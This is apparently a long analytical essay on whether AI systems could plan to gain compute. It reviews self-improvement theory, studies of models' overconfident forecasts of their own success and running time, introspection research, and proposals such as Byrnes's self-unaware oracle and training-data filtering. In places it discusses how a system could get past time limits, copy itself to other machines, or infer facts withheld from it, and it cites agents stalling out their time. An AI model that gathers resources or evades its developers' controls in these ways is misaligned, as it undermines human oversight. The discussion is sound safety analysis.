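Zhang and colleagues doubt that AI systems can keep improving themselves without much fuller self-knowledge. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that machines usually build things simpler than themselves, while living things can have offspring that are equally or more complex. He proposed that a machine above a critical level of complexity could also build things at least as complex as itself. His imaginary self-reproducing machine carries a blueprint of itself. One part copies the blueprint without interpreting it, another builds a new machine from it, and a third coordinates the process.

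Von Neumann's copier also suggests that a system would need little self-understanding to run a copy of itself elsewhere, because copying a file does not require knowing what is in it. Getting access to the file and to a suitable machine is harder, and depends on the deployment and who controls it.

To move from copying to improvement, Zhang and colleagues use a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain its own source code and work on it. One can therefore construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates what happened and writes a modified version of itself:

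new program = M(V(simulation of the old program))

V is the evaluation and M the modification. Zhang and colleagues call this ability to simulate oneself introspection, a stricter sense of the word than direct access to one's own states. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification, in which each version produces the next, only if it starts with this structure. They think current language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning fragments of approximate self-knowledge.

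Zhang and colleagues' evidence includes attempts at self-improvement that stalled. Language models that revise their own answers tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often fail to correct their reasoning and may make it worse. Zhang and colleagues also note that the Darwin Gödel Machine still depends on external benchmarks and on criteria that people designed.

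The cases above do not refute the conjecture, which concerns something more demanding. Under the supporting theorem, a self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must contain a description of itself and a way to read it. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its language model, and its tests come from outside. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule was a single gain. Halving training time through successive 1% cuts would take 69 rounds, and nothing in the case suggests that many were available.

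But a plan to gain compute can succeed even if it yields only one improvement, such as making the system's code 23% faster. So if the threshold exists, it might limit how far self-improvement can go, but it would not prevent the first useful steps, which need only code, a test and something that can propose edits.

The evidence for the threshold is also weaker than the theorem. The lack of a reliable test can explain the failures without outside feedback, and in that case a better test might help more than a better self-model. Models can also get worse as they train on text that earlier models wrote, which is called model collapse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this would affect even a system with a perfect self-model, so a plateau alone can't show that introspection is missing.

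Even in their formal model, complete access to the source code isn't enough to judge a change. They prove that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement, and they avoid this problem by considering only behaviour within a limited simulation. Their ideal program therefore tests changes by running something, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. The main differences are that it runs the test within itself and can modify all of its own code.

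Zhang and colleagues want a "functional" self-model that predicts how the system processes inputs, makes mistakes and responds to changes. They don't insist on a copy of every weight either. Their self-model is far more detailed than a response curve, but it is still a model of behaviour. They mention a proposal that a functional description at the right level of detail would be enough, and object that any such summary leaves something out and could mislead a system that relies on it. The missed synergies in Tomaszewski's experiment are a small example of this.

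The disagreement is therefore about whether outside tests can catch, over a long series of changes, what a coarse self-model misses. To find out, researchers could give two copies of a self-improving agent the same tests, but give only one copy detailed access to its own internals. If the copy without access repeatedly stalled while the other kept improving, that would support the conjecture.

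## How accurate are the coarse self-models of present AI systems?

A coarse self-model can support many plans about compute, but only if it is roughly right about what the plan depends on. Researchers have tested how accurate these self-models are by asking AI systems whether they will succeed at a task, or how long it will take them, and then letting them try. The systems usually overestimate how often they will succeed, and recent agents usually overestimate how long a task will take.

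### Predicting success on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models 1,140 short Python programming tasks from BigCodeBench. They asked each model for the probability that it would solve a task in one attempt, and separately had it try the task. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and the newest were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers turned off long reasoning in the models that have it, because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

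Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, although the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

A model can be overconfident on average and still give lower estimates of success on the tasks that are harder for it. Barkan and colleagues measured how well models do this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen task the model solved received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen task it failed, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

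Suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 90%, 80% and 70% on three tasks that it solves, and at 85% and 60% on two that it fails. The solved task has the higher estimate in four of the six possible pairs of a solved and a failed task, so the AUROC is 0.67. The average estimate is 77%, but the model solved only 60% of the tasks. A planner that knows its average error can correct it by subtracting 17 points from every estimate, but this would not improve the AUROC because the order of the tasks would stay the same.

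Most models had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates sorted tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family, and most Claude models still scored below several GPT and Llama models.

### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues then tested how models use such estimates. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was then told whether the code had passed and how much it had earned so far. Earlier contracts stayed in its context, so it could learn from them.

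The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that all their original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Each model went through all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, so exactly half of its contracts were within its ability. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that always knew whether it would succeed would average 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over nine. Because the researchers left out tasks that only some models could solve, the solvable contracts were probably easier to recognise than they would be in practice.

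Only some models learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the time by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT 4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly nothing. Even the models that learned stayed overconfident. Half of the contracts were too hard for them, but they estimated their average chance of success at above 50%. Their AUROC rose only slightly, meaning they got little better at telling good contracts from bad ones, so most of the extra profit came from accepting less often.

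### Reasonable decisions from wrong estimates

A model might state one probability and act on another. To check for this, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, then found the cut-off in stated probability that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

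A model that cared only about average profit would accept any contract with a chance above 50%. The models were more cautious. Suppose a model with no winnings accepts only above 80%. At exactly 80%, accepting and declining must be worth the same to it. If u is the value it places on each amount of money, then

0.8 × u(+$1) + 0.2 × u(−$1) = u($0)

If u($0) = 0 and u(+$1) = 1, then u(−$1) = −4, so this model weights a $1 loss four times as heavily as a $1 gain. The 80% figure is only an example, but Barkan and colleagues found some risk aversion in every model they tested.

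They conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the estimates, and that the models did badly because the estimates were too high. Caution can hide this kind of error. If a model gives an 80% chance of success to contracts that it fulfils half the time, accepting only contracts it rates at 80% or higher maximises profit. A model that had learned to discount its own estimates would also behave like a risk-averse one, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

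### Knowing when to give up

To test models on longer work, Barkan and colleagues gave them 499 SWE-bench tasks and allowed up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, on each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of finishing successfully. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the model got to know the task, but for most models they did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The researchers allowed models to reason at length in this test, but those that did estimated their chances no better than the others.

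The same problem appears when agents estimate how much compute they still need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents finish a task with no limit and recorded every step. They then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same agent to give a range for how many more tokens it would need, or to say that the task had become impossible. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on puzzles, web searches, SWE-bench and a warehouse simulation where the budget was money, time and storage space. In all twenty combinations of model and task, the agents underestimated their remaining needs more often than they overestimated them. In runs that failed, they usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and mostly recognised the failure only in the last fifth.

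A late warning still has some value. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping whenever an agent declared a task impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen-7B, at predicting whether it could finish from 25.5% to about 90%. The model remained poor at estimating amounts, and even after further training its ranges contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

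Some of the error in these forecasts arises because the same agent can use very different amounts of compute on the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each SWE-bench task. On average, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. The models' predictions of their own token use, made before starting, had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low. With this much variation, no self-model could predict a single run exactly, but an accurate one would not be too low on average.

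Not all newer systems are overconfident. In early tests for their AgentTime benchmark, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to score their own work after rebuilding a program from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave scores in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50. Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. A correction that works for one version of a model could therefore make its successor's estimates worse.

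### How long will this take you?

Language models are worse at judging how long a task will take them than whether they will succeed at it. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, from writing a "hello world" program to writing a legal document summary, and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.11 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.60 times. Their estimates rose somewhat with the true durations, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were closer on average, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the true duration, but their estimates had no significant correlation with it.

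A planner may only need to know which of two tasks will take longer. When Garikaparthi paired tasks at random, the models got nearly all the pairs right, since one task often took two to four times as long as the other. He then assembled 26 harder pairs, including 11 he called counter-intuitive because the task labeled harder took less time. For example, programming one kind of memory cache was labeled hard but took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labeled medium took 10.1. GPT-5 was right on 2 of the 11. Random guessing would do that badly only about 3% of the time, which suggests that GPT-5 was judging by apparent difficulty.

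Many of these pairs differed by only a second or two, and mistaking 9.4 seconds for 10.1 would rarely affect a plan. Some gaps were larger. A task that involved swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds, while a slightly harder beginner's exercise took 4.7.

The models were also poor at estimating how long a task had taken. GPT-4o estimated that its answers had taken 42 seconds when they had taken about 8, and in a test with longer tasks it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes.

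### Why a model cannot see its own speed

The tokens a model receives don't record how much time has passed. In Garikaparthi's example, the same 200 tokens of code take about 4 seconds to write on a data-centre GPU, 8 seconds through a company's online service and 20 seconds on a home computer. Some providers also sell the same model at several speeds.

Knowing its own weights in full would therefore not tell a model how fast it runs. Speed depends on the chips, how many other users they are serving, and the network. To predict its running time, a model also has to know how much it will write. When Garikaparthi turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, the model produced three to five times as many tokens, but its time estimates fell from 0.78 to 0.59 of the true times. It seemed to base its estimates on the task without allowing for its own reasoning.

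Feedback may help a model estimate how long it will take on a task. In a small test, GPT-5 at first overestimated its times by an average factor of 13.2. After Garikaparthi told it how wrong it had been on one task, the average factor on five new tasks was 2.3. The improvement may be partly due to the change of tasks, and individual estimates were still off by a factor of 2 to 4.

### Agents with a clock

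Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer systems on 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects lasting many hours. They ran Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the companies' own coding tools, where the agents could check the time. In separate runs, they asked the agent to work on each task for three different durations, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
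|---|---|---|---|
| Typical miss when asked to work for a set time | 2.86× | 1.77× | 1.18× |
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical miss when forecasting its own running time | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |

The typical miss averages the factors by which runs missed the requested time, so a run that takes twice the requested time counts the same as one that takes half. Fable usually ran over on short requests and stopped early on long ones. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long, compared with 5.0 times for Sol and 12.1 times for Astra. Running Fable in OpenAI's tool and Astra in Anthropic's changed the results much less than changing the model did.

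Part of Fable's problem was that it checked the time too late. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the time, apparently started counting from that check, and answered after 15 minutes. This run used OpenAI's tool, but Fable tended to count from its first time check in both tools.

Astra was far better than the other agents at working for a requested duration, but not at forecasting how long a task would take. The researchers asked each agent for a forecast and timed a separate run with no time limit. All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Sol's forecasts averaged about three times the actual time at every length, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. Dividing by a constant would do little for Fable and Astra, because their forecasts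 averaged only 1.3 and 1.4 times the actual time and most of their error varied from task to task.

An earlier study in the same project shows that a forecast can be right by accident. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted about 90 minutes for nearly every program they had to rebuild. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated, but GPT-5.5 took an average of only 17.5 minutes.

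When asked how long their finished runs had taken on 23 tasks, the agents answered accurately if they could see evidence of time. With the run's timestamps and tool timings available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed these cues, Sol's typical error rose to 5.38×, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6×. Much of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions, and without those their errors were 1.7× and 1.4×. An agent with no sense of time can therefore still learn its own timing well from a log of past runs. The agents on the message board applied the same remedy when they used an outside counter to find out when their runs would end.

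### Which errors would change a plan?

In the machine example, the true gain from each doubling was 0.15, and the system made the best choice as long as its estimate was between 0.10 and 0.20, a tolerance of about a third either way. Whether the measured errors fall within that tolerance depends on where they enter the plan.

Errors about running time change the cost a system expects. Suppose the system hires its machines by the minute, and the price of 5 per machine assumes it knows how long the task takes. If it believes the task takes twice as long, it will expect to pay 10 per machine. If its other beliefs are correct, it would choose as follows.

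| Believed running time compared with the true one | Machines it asks for | Loss from the error |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 times | 1 | 15 |
| 1.5 to 3 times | 2 | 5 |
| 0.75 to 1.5 times | 4 | 0 |
| 0.375 to 0.75 times | 8 | 5 |
| Less than 0.375 times | 16 | 30 |

Fable's and Astra's average overestimates are within the harmless range, but their typical errors on a single task are outside it. Sol's average forecast is three times too high, which is at the boundary between hiring one machine and two. An overestimate never loses more than an underestimate by the same factor, and it loses less when the factor is large: a forecast four times too high loses 15, and one four times too low loses 30. An agent hires too few machines only if its forecast is more than 1.5 times too high, which is probably common for Sol and less so for the other two. If an agent paid by the token instead, the underestimates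 that Bai and colleagues found could lead it to hire too many. One timed run would correct most of either error, although the next run might still take half or twice as long.

Overconfidence about success affects a different decision, whether to take on a task at all. A system that thinks it succeeds 70% of the time, when it really succeeds 20% of the time, may still ask for the right number of machines, but it would accept one of Barkan's contracts at those odds and lose 60 cents on average. It would also choose the wrong tasks and persist with hopeless ones. A record of past successes could correct this. The models in the contract experiment had to learn from their record unaided, but a planner could use an ordinary program to lower every estimate by the average past error.

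None of these experiments asked a model how much its chances would improve with twice the compute, which is the belief that matters most in the machine example. AgentTime did measure how scores changed with more time. Astra worked about 12 times as long on the longest request as on the shortest, or three and a half doublings, and scored higher on 23% of tasks. Even if each of those tasks had gone from failure to success and no score had fallen, the average gain would be only about 0.06 per doubling. Scores did fall on some tasks, and each agent ran each task only once per duration, so chance accounts for some of the changes. An agent that assumed a gain of 0.15 would buy too much time on most of these tasks and too little on a few. In one computer-use task, for example, Fable's score rose from 36% to 100% when the request went from 15 minutes to an hour.

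A clock corrects an agent's wrong belief about time, but the agent may not act on the correction. Fable had a clock and still missed nearly every requested duration. Astra usually finished on time, but in 14 of the 158 runs whose records the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish the task and then slept until the time was up. Astra's small overruns would matter more under a hard deadline.

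### Can a model look inward instead?

A model with introspection might predict its own results without a clock or a record. Early tests of self-knowledge did not separate introspection from what a model had read. For example, Miller and Rajakumar (2024) report in *AIs are becoming more self-aware. Here's why that matters* that models typically scored around 50% at the end of 2024 on the four-option questions of Laine et al.'s Situational Awareness Dataset.

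*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's predictions about itself draw on more than its training data. The researchers trained one model to predict simple features of its own answers, such as whether a number it would give is even, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model draws only on its training data, the second should predict the first model's answers equally well. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. The advantage appeared only after training and only for simple features. The models could not predict long outputs such as stories, and the skill did not carry over to related tasks.

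Later tests have found less evidence of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), another model that saw the same prompt and text could judge it just as well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers about sentences with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences, and found no clear evidence of introspection about grammar. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated Binder and colleagues' design with two small models, which predicted how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself.

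*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour better than explanations from other models did, even stronger models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model is better at modelling itself than other models are, but doubts that this shows any explicit awareness of its own processing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access to themselves on certain tasks in favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

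The test closest to a decision about compute is a game in Ackerman (2026), *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. A model can answer each question itself or pass it to a simulated teammate whose accuracy it has seen, and the aim is to get as many right as possible. Some of the 17 models tested were more likely to hand over questions they would probably get wrong, even after Ackerman controlled for how hard the questions looked. The link was weak, with partial correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 at most, and it varied between sets of questions. The models also relied heavily on how hard a question looked, which an outside observer could judge too.

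## Would withholding technical details prevent such plans?

Developers who don't want a system to plan to get more compute could try withholding information from it. The effect would depend on whether they withhold facts about how it works, facts about how it is deployed, or feedback on its past results. The most radical option is to build a system with no concept of itself.

| What developers withhold | Plans this would hinder | Plans it would hardly affect | How the system might get it anyway |
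|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Speeding up its own code; retraining or editing its own model | Running longer; using more copies | Reading code that its task requires; running tests |
| Deployment facts | Getting past a time limit; starting copies; moving to another machine | Using the time it has more efficiently; writing a plan for someone else to carry out | Inspecting the machine it runs on; timing its own runs |
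| Feedback on its results | Choosing how many copies to run, which tasks to take and when to give up | Simply asking for more time or more machines | Checking its own answers; reading published tests of its model |
| The concept of "me" | Keeping itself running; collecting compute for its own later use | Using a language model as a tool, as the paperclip script does | Inferring it from text about AI systems, or from training on tasks |

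Hiding the mechanism affects the fewest plans, and developers often have a reason to share it. AlphaEvolve's models could speed up Gemini's training only because engineers gave them the code and timed the results. An AI system needs this kind of detail to improve AI software, so withholding it makes sense only for systems that do other work.

A system can also use feedback to make up for missing technical facts. Suppose it wants to speed up a program with three settings, each with 12 possible values. With a manual that lists the right values, it needs one run. Without the manual, if it can measure each setting's effect separately, it can try the values one at a time and will need about 20 runs on average. If it only learns whether all three settings are right together, it will need about 865. At ten minutes a run, withholding the manual would delay it by about three hours, and withholding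 the separate measurements as well would delay it by about six days. Claude similarly tested one setting at a time to find out why training jobs were crashing.

Deployment facts are harder to hide from an agent because it needs some of them, such as its deadline, to do its task. It can also measure others itself, as the agents on the message board did.

### An oracle with no idea that it exists

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, proposed withholding the concept of "me" from an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle would build a model of the world by predicting hidden parts of a large body of data, such as everything on the internet. One of his examples was a future descendant of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced that year.

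Byrnes calls a system self-unaware if its model of the world gives no special status to the system, its parts or its effects. Such a system running on a supercomputer in Mexico might learn from the news that an AI project is using this supercomputer, but it wouldn't conclude that the project is "me". If it were working through a lot of anthropology, its world model wouldn't contain that fact. Kokotajlo's OracleBot is much the same.

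Byrnes thinks that no amount of third-person information can produce a first-person point of view, much as David Hume claimed that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Perry's example of a lost guidebook writer gives this some support, since more facts about the trails would not have told the writer where he was. But the writer already had a concept of himself and only needed to find his place on the map. Byrnes wants a system that never looks for its place on the map, which is a stronger requirement.

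Programmers would use this oracle by writing ordinary code to search its world model. Nobody could talk to it, because that model doesn't represent the oracle as receiving questions or giving answers. To find a cancer treatment, the code would search for the most probable scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. If the model contained three such scenarios, with probabilities of 0.03%, 0.01% and 0.002%, the code would print the first. That scenario might describe a scientist who finds that two therapies work together, and people could then try the combination.

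Follow-up questions are more complicated. Once newspapers report the cure, the oracle will learn that a self-unaware oracle in Mexico found it. If someone then asks for an Alzheimer's treatment, the most likely scenario may be that the scientists in Mexico ask their oracle. The system would then have to predict its own answer without knowing that the answer is its own. It can't do this perfectly, because it would have to simulate itself simulating itself without end. Byrnes worried that if it wrongly predicted that the Mexican oracle would manipulate people, its answer would contain the manipulation. He thought this error very unlikely, but suggested asking how a group with no access to any AI oracle might find the treatment.

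### Why he thought it would be safe

Many writers on AI safety expect capable systems with almost any goal to protect themselves and gather resources, because both usually help achieve the goal. Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument. Byrnes thought that a system that doesn't know it is a physical calculation could not have such goals. It could not plan to stay switched on or want more compute for itself, because nothing in its world model would represent the thing that might be switched off or given more compute.

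He did see a risk that the oracle would describe a treatment but leave out that it starts a plague, because that detail was not part of the question. He proposed checking that the scenario's probability isn't tiny, and asking how the treatment would affect lifespan and the environment. The answers might be wrong, but he trusted that they would not be manipulative.

The oracle could still produce plans for more compute. Byrnes wanted people to be able to improve it by asking about it in the third person. He imagined them holding up a giant mirror and asking how scientists might make this type of system better. A sensible answer could be to run it on more machines or train it for longer. The oracle would then have made a good plan for its own compute without knowing that the compute was its own, and people would decide whether to carry out the plan. The paperclip script also needed no concept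 of "me", but it was dangerous because it would have run without people deciding that it should.

Byrnes also limited the idea to oracles. In a footnote, he writes that a self-unaware agent would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to that model, with results that are hard to predict. Most systems in the documented cases involving compute are agents that act and then see the results, so his safety argument doesn't cover them.

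### Could anyone build it?

One commenter on the essay accepted that such an oracle would probably avoid the dangers of goal-seeking systems, but thought nobody knew how to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict it better if it knows it has an effect. For example, if its answers appear in the news, it can predict the reports more accurately once it recognises the answers as its own. Training for accurate prediction might therefore produce self-awareness unintentionally. The commenter also pointed out that one of Byrnes's examples, an algorithm loosely modelled on the human cortex, sounded like a description of people, who are self-aware.

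Byrnes conceded part of this and corrected another of his examples, an imagined computer of unlimited power that searches for the simplest way to predict all the data on the internet. He had said it would be self-unaware, but he now said the prediction program it picks might be self-aware.

His reply also shows how little a system may need to start with. He wrote that a system could correctly believe that it is a predictive model and probably runs on some physical hardware, without knowing what hardware. It could then start reasoning about the hardware and look for news stories about AI projects. He gave this example to show that self-awareness doesn't require a perfect simulation of oneself, and this was exactly the belief he wanted to exclude. The example is also a good argument against withholding only the details, because a system with category-level self-knowledge and a concept of itself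 already knows what to look for and can often find deployment facts.

Byrnes's proposal would have excluded the belief through the program's structure. In a toy version he called unrealistic, a programmer lists a huge number of possible world models, none of which contains anything labelled "me" or "my actions". A simple controller compares each model's predictions with the data, gives more weight to the better predictors and outputs the best. The controller does all the learning, so the world models never need to represent the controller. Byrnes said he was still trying to understand whether a strong, practical system could separate the two in this way.

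### Cutting self-knowledge rather than data

Another commenter suggested that a system would stay unaware if its data contained nothing the system itself had influenced, but doubted that anyone could clean data well enough. The commenter had worked at a company that collected personal data about internet users and removed identifying details before sending the data to Europe. The cleaned data met the legal standard, but the company later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people.

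This is a problem for any plan to remove every clue about an AI system from a large body of text. Byrnes replied that he didn't want to clean the data. To learn that its decisions affect the world, a system needs to know both what it did, such as writing a 0 to a certain place in memory, and what happened as a result, such as a programmer changing the code. The second kind of information is everywhere in the outside world, so he proposed withholding only the first, by keeping information about the system's own processing out of its world model. Programmers might be able to prove that the two never mix, even without fully understanding the world model.

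Even with this separation, facts about the physical machine can get into the calculation. Byrnes mentions that this can happen through race conditions, bugs in which a program's result depends on which of two operations finishes first. In a later post he describes a computer that takes longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0. A system with access to the timing would discover this and use it to improve its predictions. He thought engineers could close such channels with ordinary security practices. A commenter was more pessimistic, arguing that the boundary between a system's inside and outside exists only in people's models of it. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, who is made of the same parts as her world, illustrates the same difficulty.

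Developers of today's assistants do the opposite of what Byrnes proposed. They train a model to answer as an assistant with a particular name, which improved self-knowledge in Laine et al.'s tests, and they often tell it in each session that it is a language model. The concept of "me" also comes in degrees, as Kokotajlo holds for self-knowledge, self-location and introspection. Developers who tried to remove some of this self-knowledge would probably weaken the concept rather than eliminate it, and might make the assistant worse at its work.

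### More compute without a plan

Some commenters thought a lack of self-awareness would not prevent the behaviour people worry about. Evolution has no self-awareness, but it has produced organisms that copy themselves and take resources. One commenter recalled a program that won a competition by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same computer could not run. It had no information about the rivals and no goal of stopping them, but the behaviour persisted because it worked.

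*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* describes how this could happen in training. A behaviour might give a system more computing power by accident and so improve its score, and training would then reinforce the behaviour. Suppose at first that one run in a thousand shows the behaviour, and that each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.5. After 17 rounds, about half of the runs will show it. The system needs no response curve, no facts about its deployment and no concept of itself, because training reinforces behaviour that raises the score whether or not the system planned it.

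Byrnes distinguished two kinds of optimisation. Bacteria find something useful by chance and then repeat it, whereas people can choose a useful action the first time because they foresee its result. He thought only foresight makes an AI system unusually dangerous, because a scheme such as taking over a power grid to avoid being switched off has too many steps to arise by chance. The commenter replied with a story about a program whose only goal is to have as many zeros in memory as possible. It finds a security hole that lets it overwrite other programs' memory, then discovers that flooding a network brings back more zeros, and eventually causes a catastrophe. The commenter admitted that the story involves a lot of luck, but pointed out that evolution did too.

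The story is a weak argument for catastrophe because it needs several lucky steps, each of which has to happen before something breaks. The memory-hogging program is a better example because its winning behaviour took a single step. Withholding self-knowledge would do little to prevent single-step behaviour like that, but it would do more to prevent plans with several steps that have to work the first time.

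The kind of training also matters. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes imagines a predictor whose developers choose all the training data, and its order, before training starts. Each correction makes the model better at predicting the text it has just seen. Because the later text is already fixed, a trick for getting easier text would bring no reward, and further training would be as likely to discard the trick as to keep it. By contrast, an agent rewarded for completing tasks can raise its score with extra compute.

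### Why Byrnes gave up the idea

Byrnes wrote that follow-up within weeks of the original essay, and by then he considered self-unawareness unnecessary. He thought that hiding information about a system's own reasoning might make it worse at modelling the world, since it is useful to know how one came to believe something. More importantly, he now thought an oracle could be safe without self-unawareness if it did nothing except answer questions, and if people asked it only about worlds without advanced AI and stopped it from learning after training.

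In the comments, he considered whether the oracle's search procedure might "decide" to seize more computing power to search better. He thought this unlikely and suggested that programmers could simply use a search procedure they understood. This would limit what the system can do, regardless of what it knows.

Byrnes soon became less confident about the safety argument. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he explains that a predictor used interactively can start to give manipulative answers instead of plain predictions if it builds its interactions with people into its model of the world. He later added a note to the follow-up saying that he was no longer personally excited about the whole approach of building safe oracles by prediction. He had already dropped self-unawareness for the reasons above.

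One commenter doubted that self-awareness was the right target. The commenter defined an agent as something that chooses its actions by their predicted consequences, so putting the sentence "I am running on this computer" into a system's memory would not make it an agent, and a system that chooses its words by their predicted effects is an agent even without that sentence. The commenter also expected someone to soon turn any powerful world model into an agent, because agents are so useful. Byrnes agreed that people would always be tempted to try less safe designs. He hoped an oracle would last long enough to help people find a better solution.

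The commenter's definition fits the evidence on compute better than Byrnes's original. The agents on the message board asked for answers and timed their runs because they could predict and check the results of their actions. A careful record of their identity would have helped them little.

### Removing facts from the training text

Developers can withhold facts more practically by removing them from a model's training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them further on such text, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that developers had tried to make safe after training, and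 their other abilities didn't suffer.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that filtering out individual tokens did less damage to other knowledge than filtering out whole documents. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model was as bad at medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. Kaplan's formula for training would put its loss on medical text about 56% higher than without filtering, but this is a rough estimate because the formula describes text in general.

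O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered text could still use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the context, for example from a search tool. This matters a great deal for plans about compute, because models nearly always get deployment facts from the context, and filtering the training text can't remove those. An agent with a search tool or access to technical documents could also look up much of the mechanism.

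Both studies removed knowledge about biology or medicine, which is easier to separate from other knowledge than knowledge about AI is. A model can program well without knowing anything about viruses, but it can hardly learn to program without learning that programs run on machines, that a larger machine does more work and that a script can start another program. These facts support most of the coarse plans, and a filter that removed them would remove much of what makes the model useful.

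In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model on data that differed only in what it contained about AI systems. Filtering out the vast majority of this material made the model less likely to choose actions that its developers would not want. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI had a larger effect, reducing the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. These results suggest that what a model reads about AI influences what it chooses to do, but the experiment did not measure whether filtering makes a model worse at planning its compute.

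### What a system can work out for itself

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "stunting" to mean limiting an AI system's mental abilities or the information it can get. Developers might run the system on slow hardware with little memory, or restrict what it can read. Bostrom warns that a system stunted too little may still find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software. He also doubts that a very intelligent system would stay ignorant, since it could learn something about its makers from the design of its own code.

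Bostrom had a superintelligence in mind, and current systems are much worse at drawing such conclusions. But the problem still applies to coarse facts, because inferring them takes little intelligence. Kokotajlo's imaginary GamerFriend, for example, doesn't need to know anything about neural networks to connect the news about its reward to its own behaviour.

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) asks what a system would need to know to scheme, meaning to behave well in training so that it can gain power later. He isn't sure how much self-locating information scheming requires, as opposed to general information about the world.

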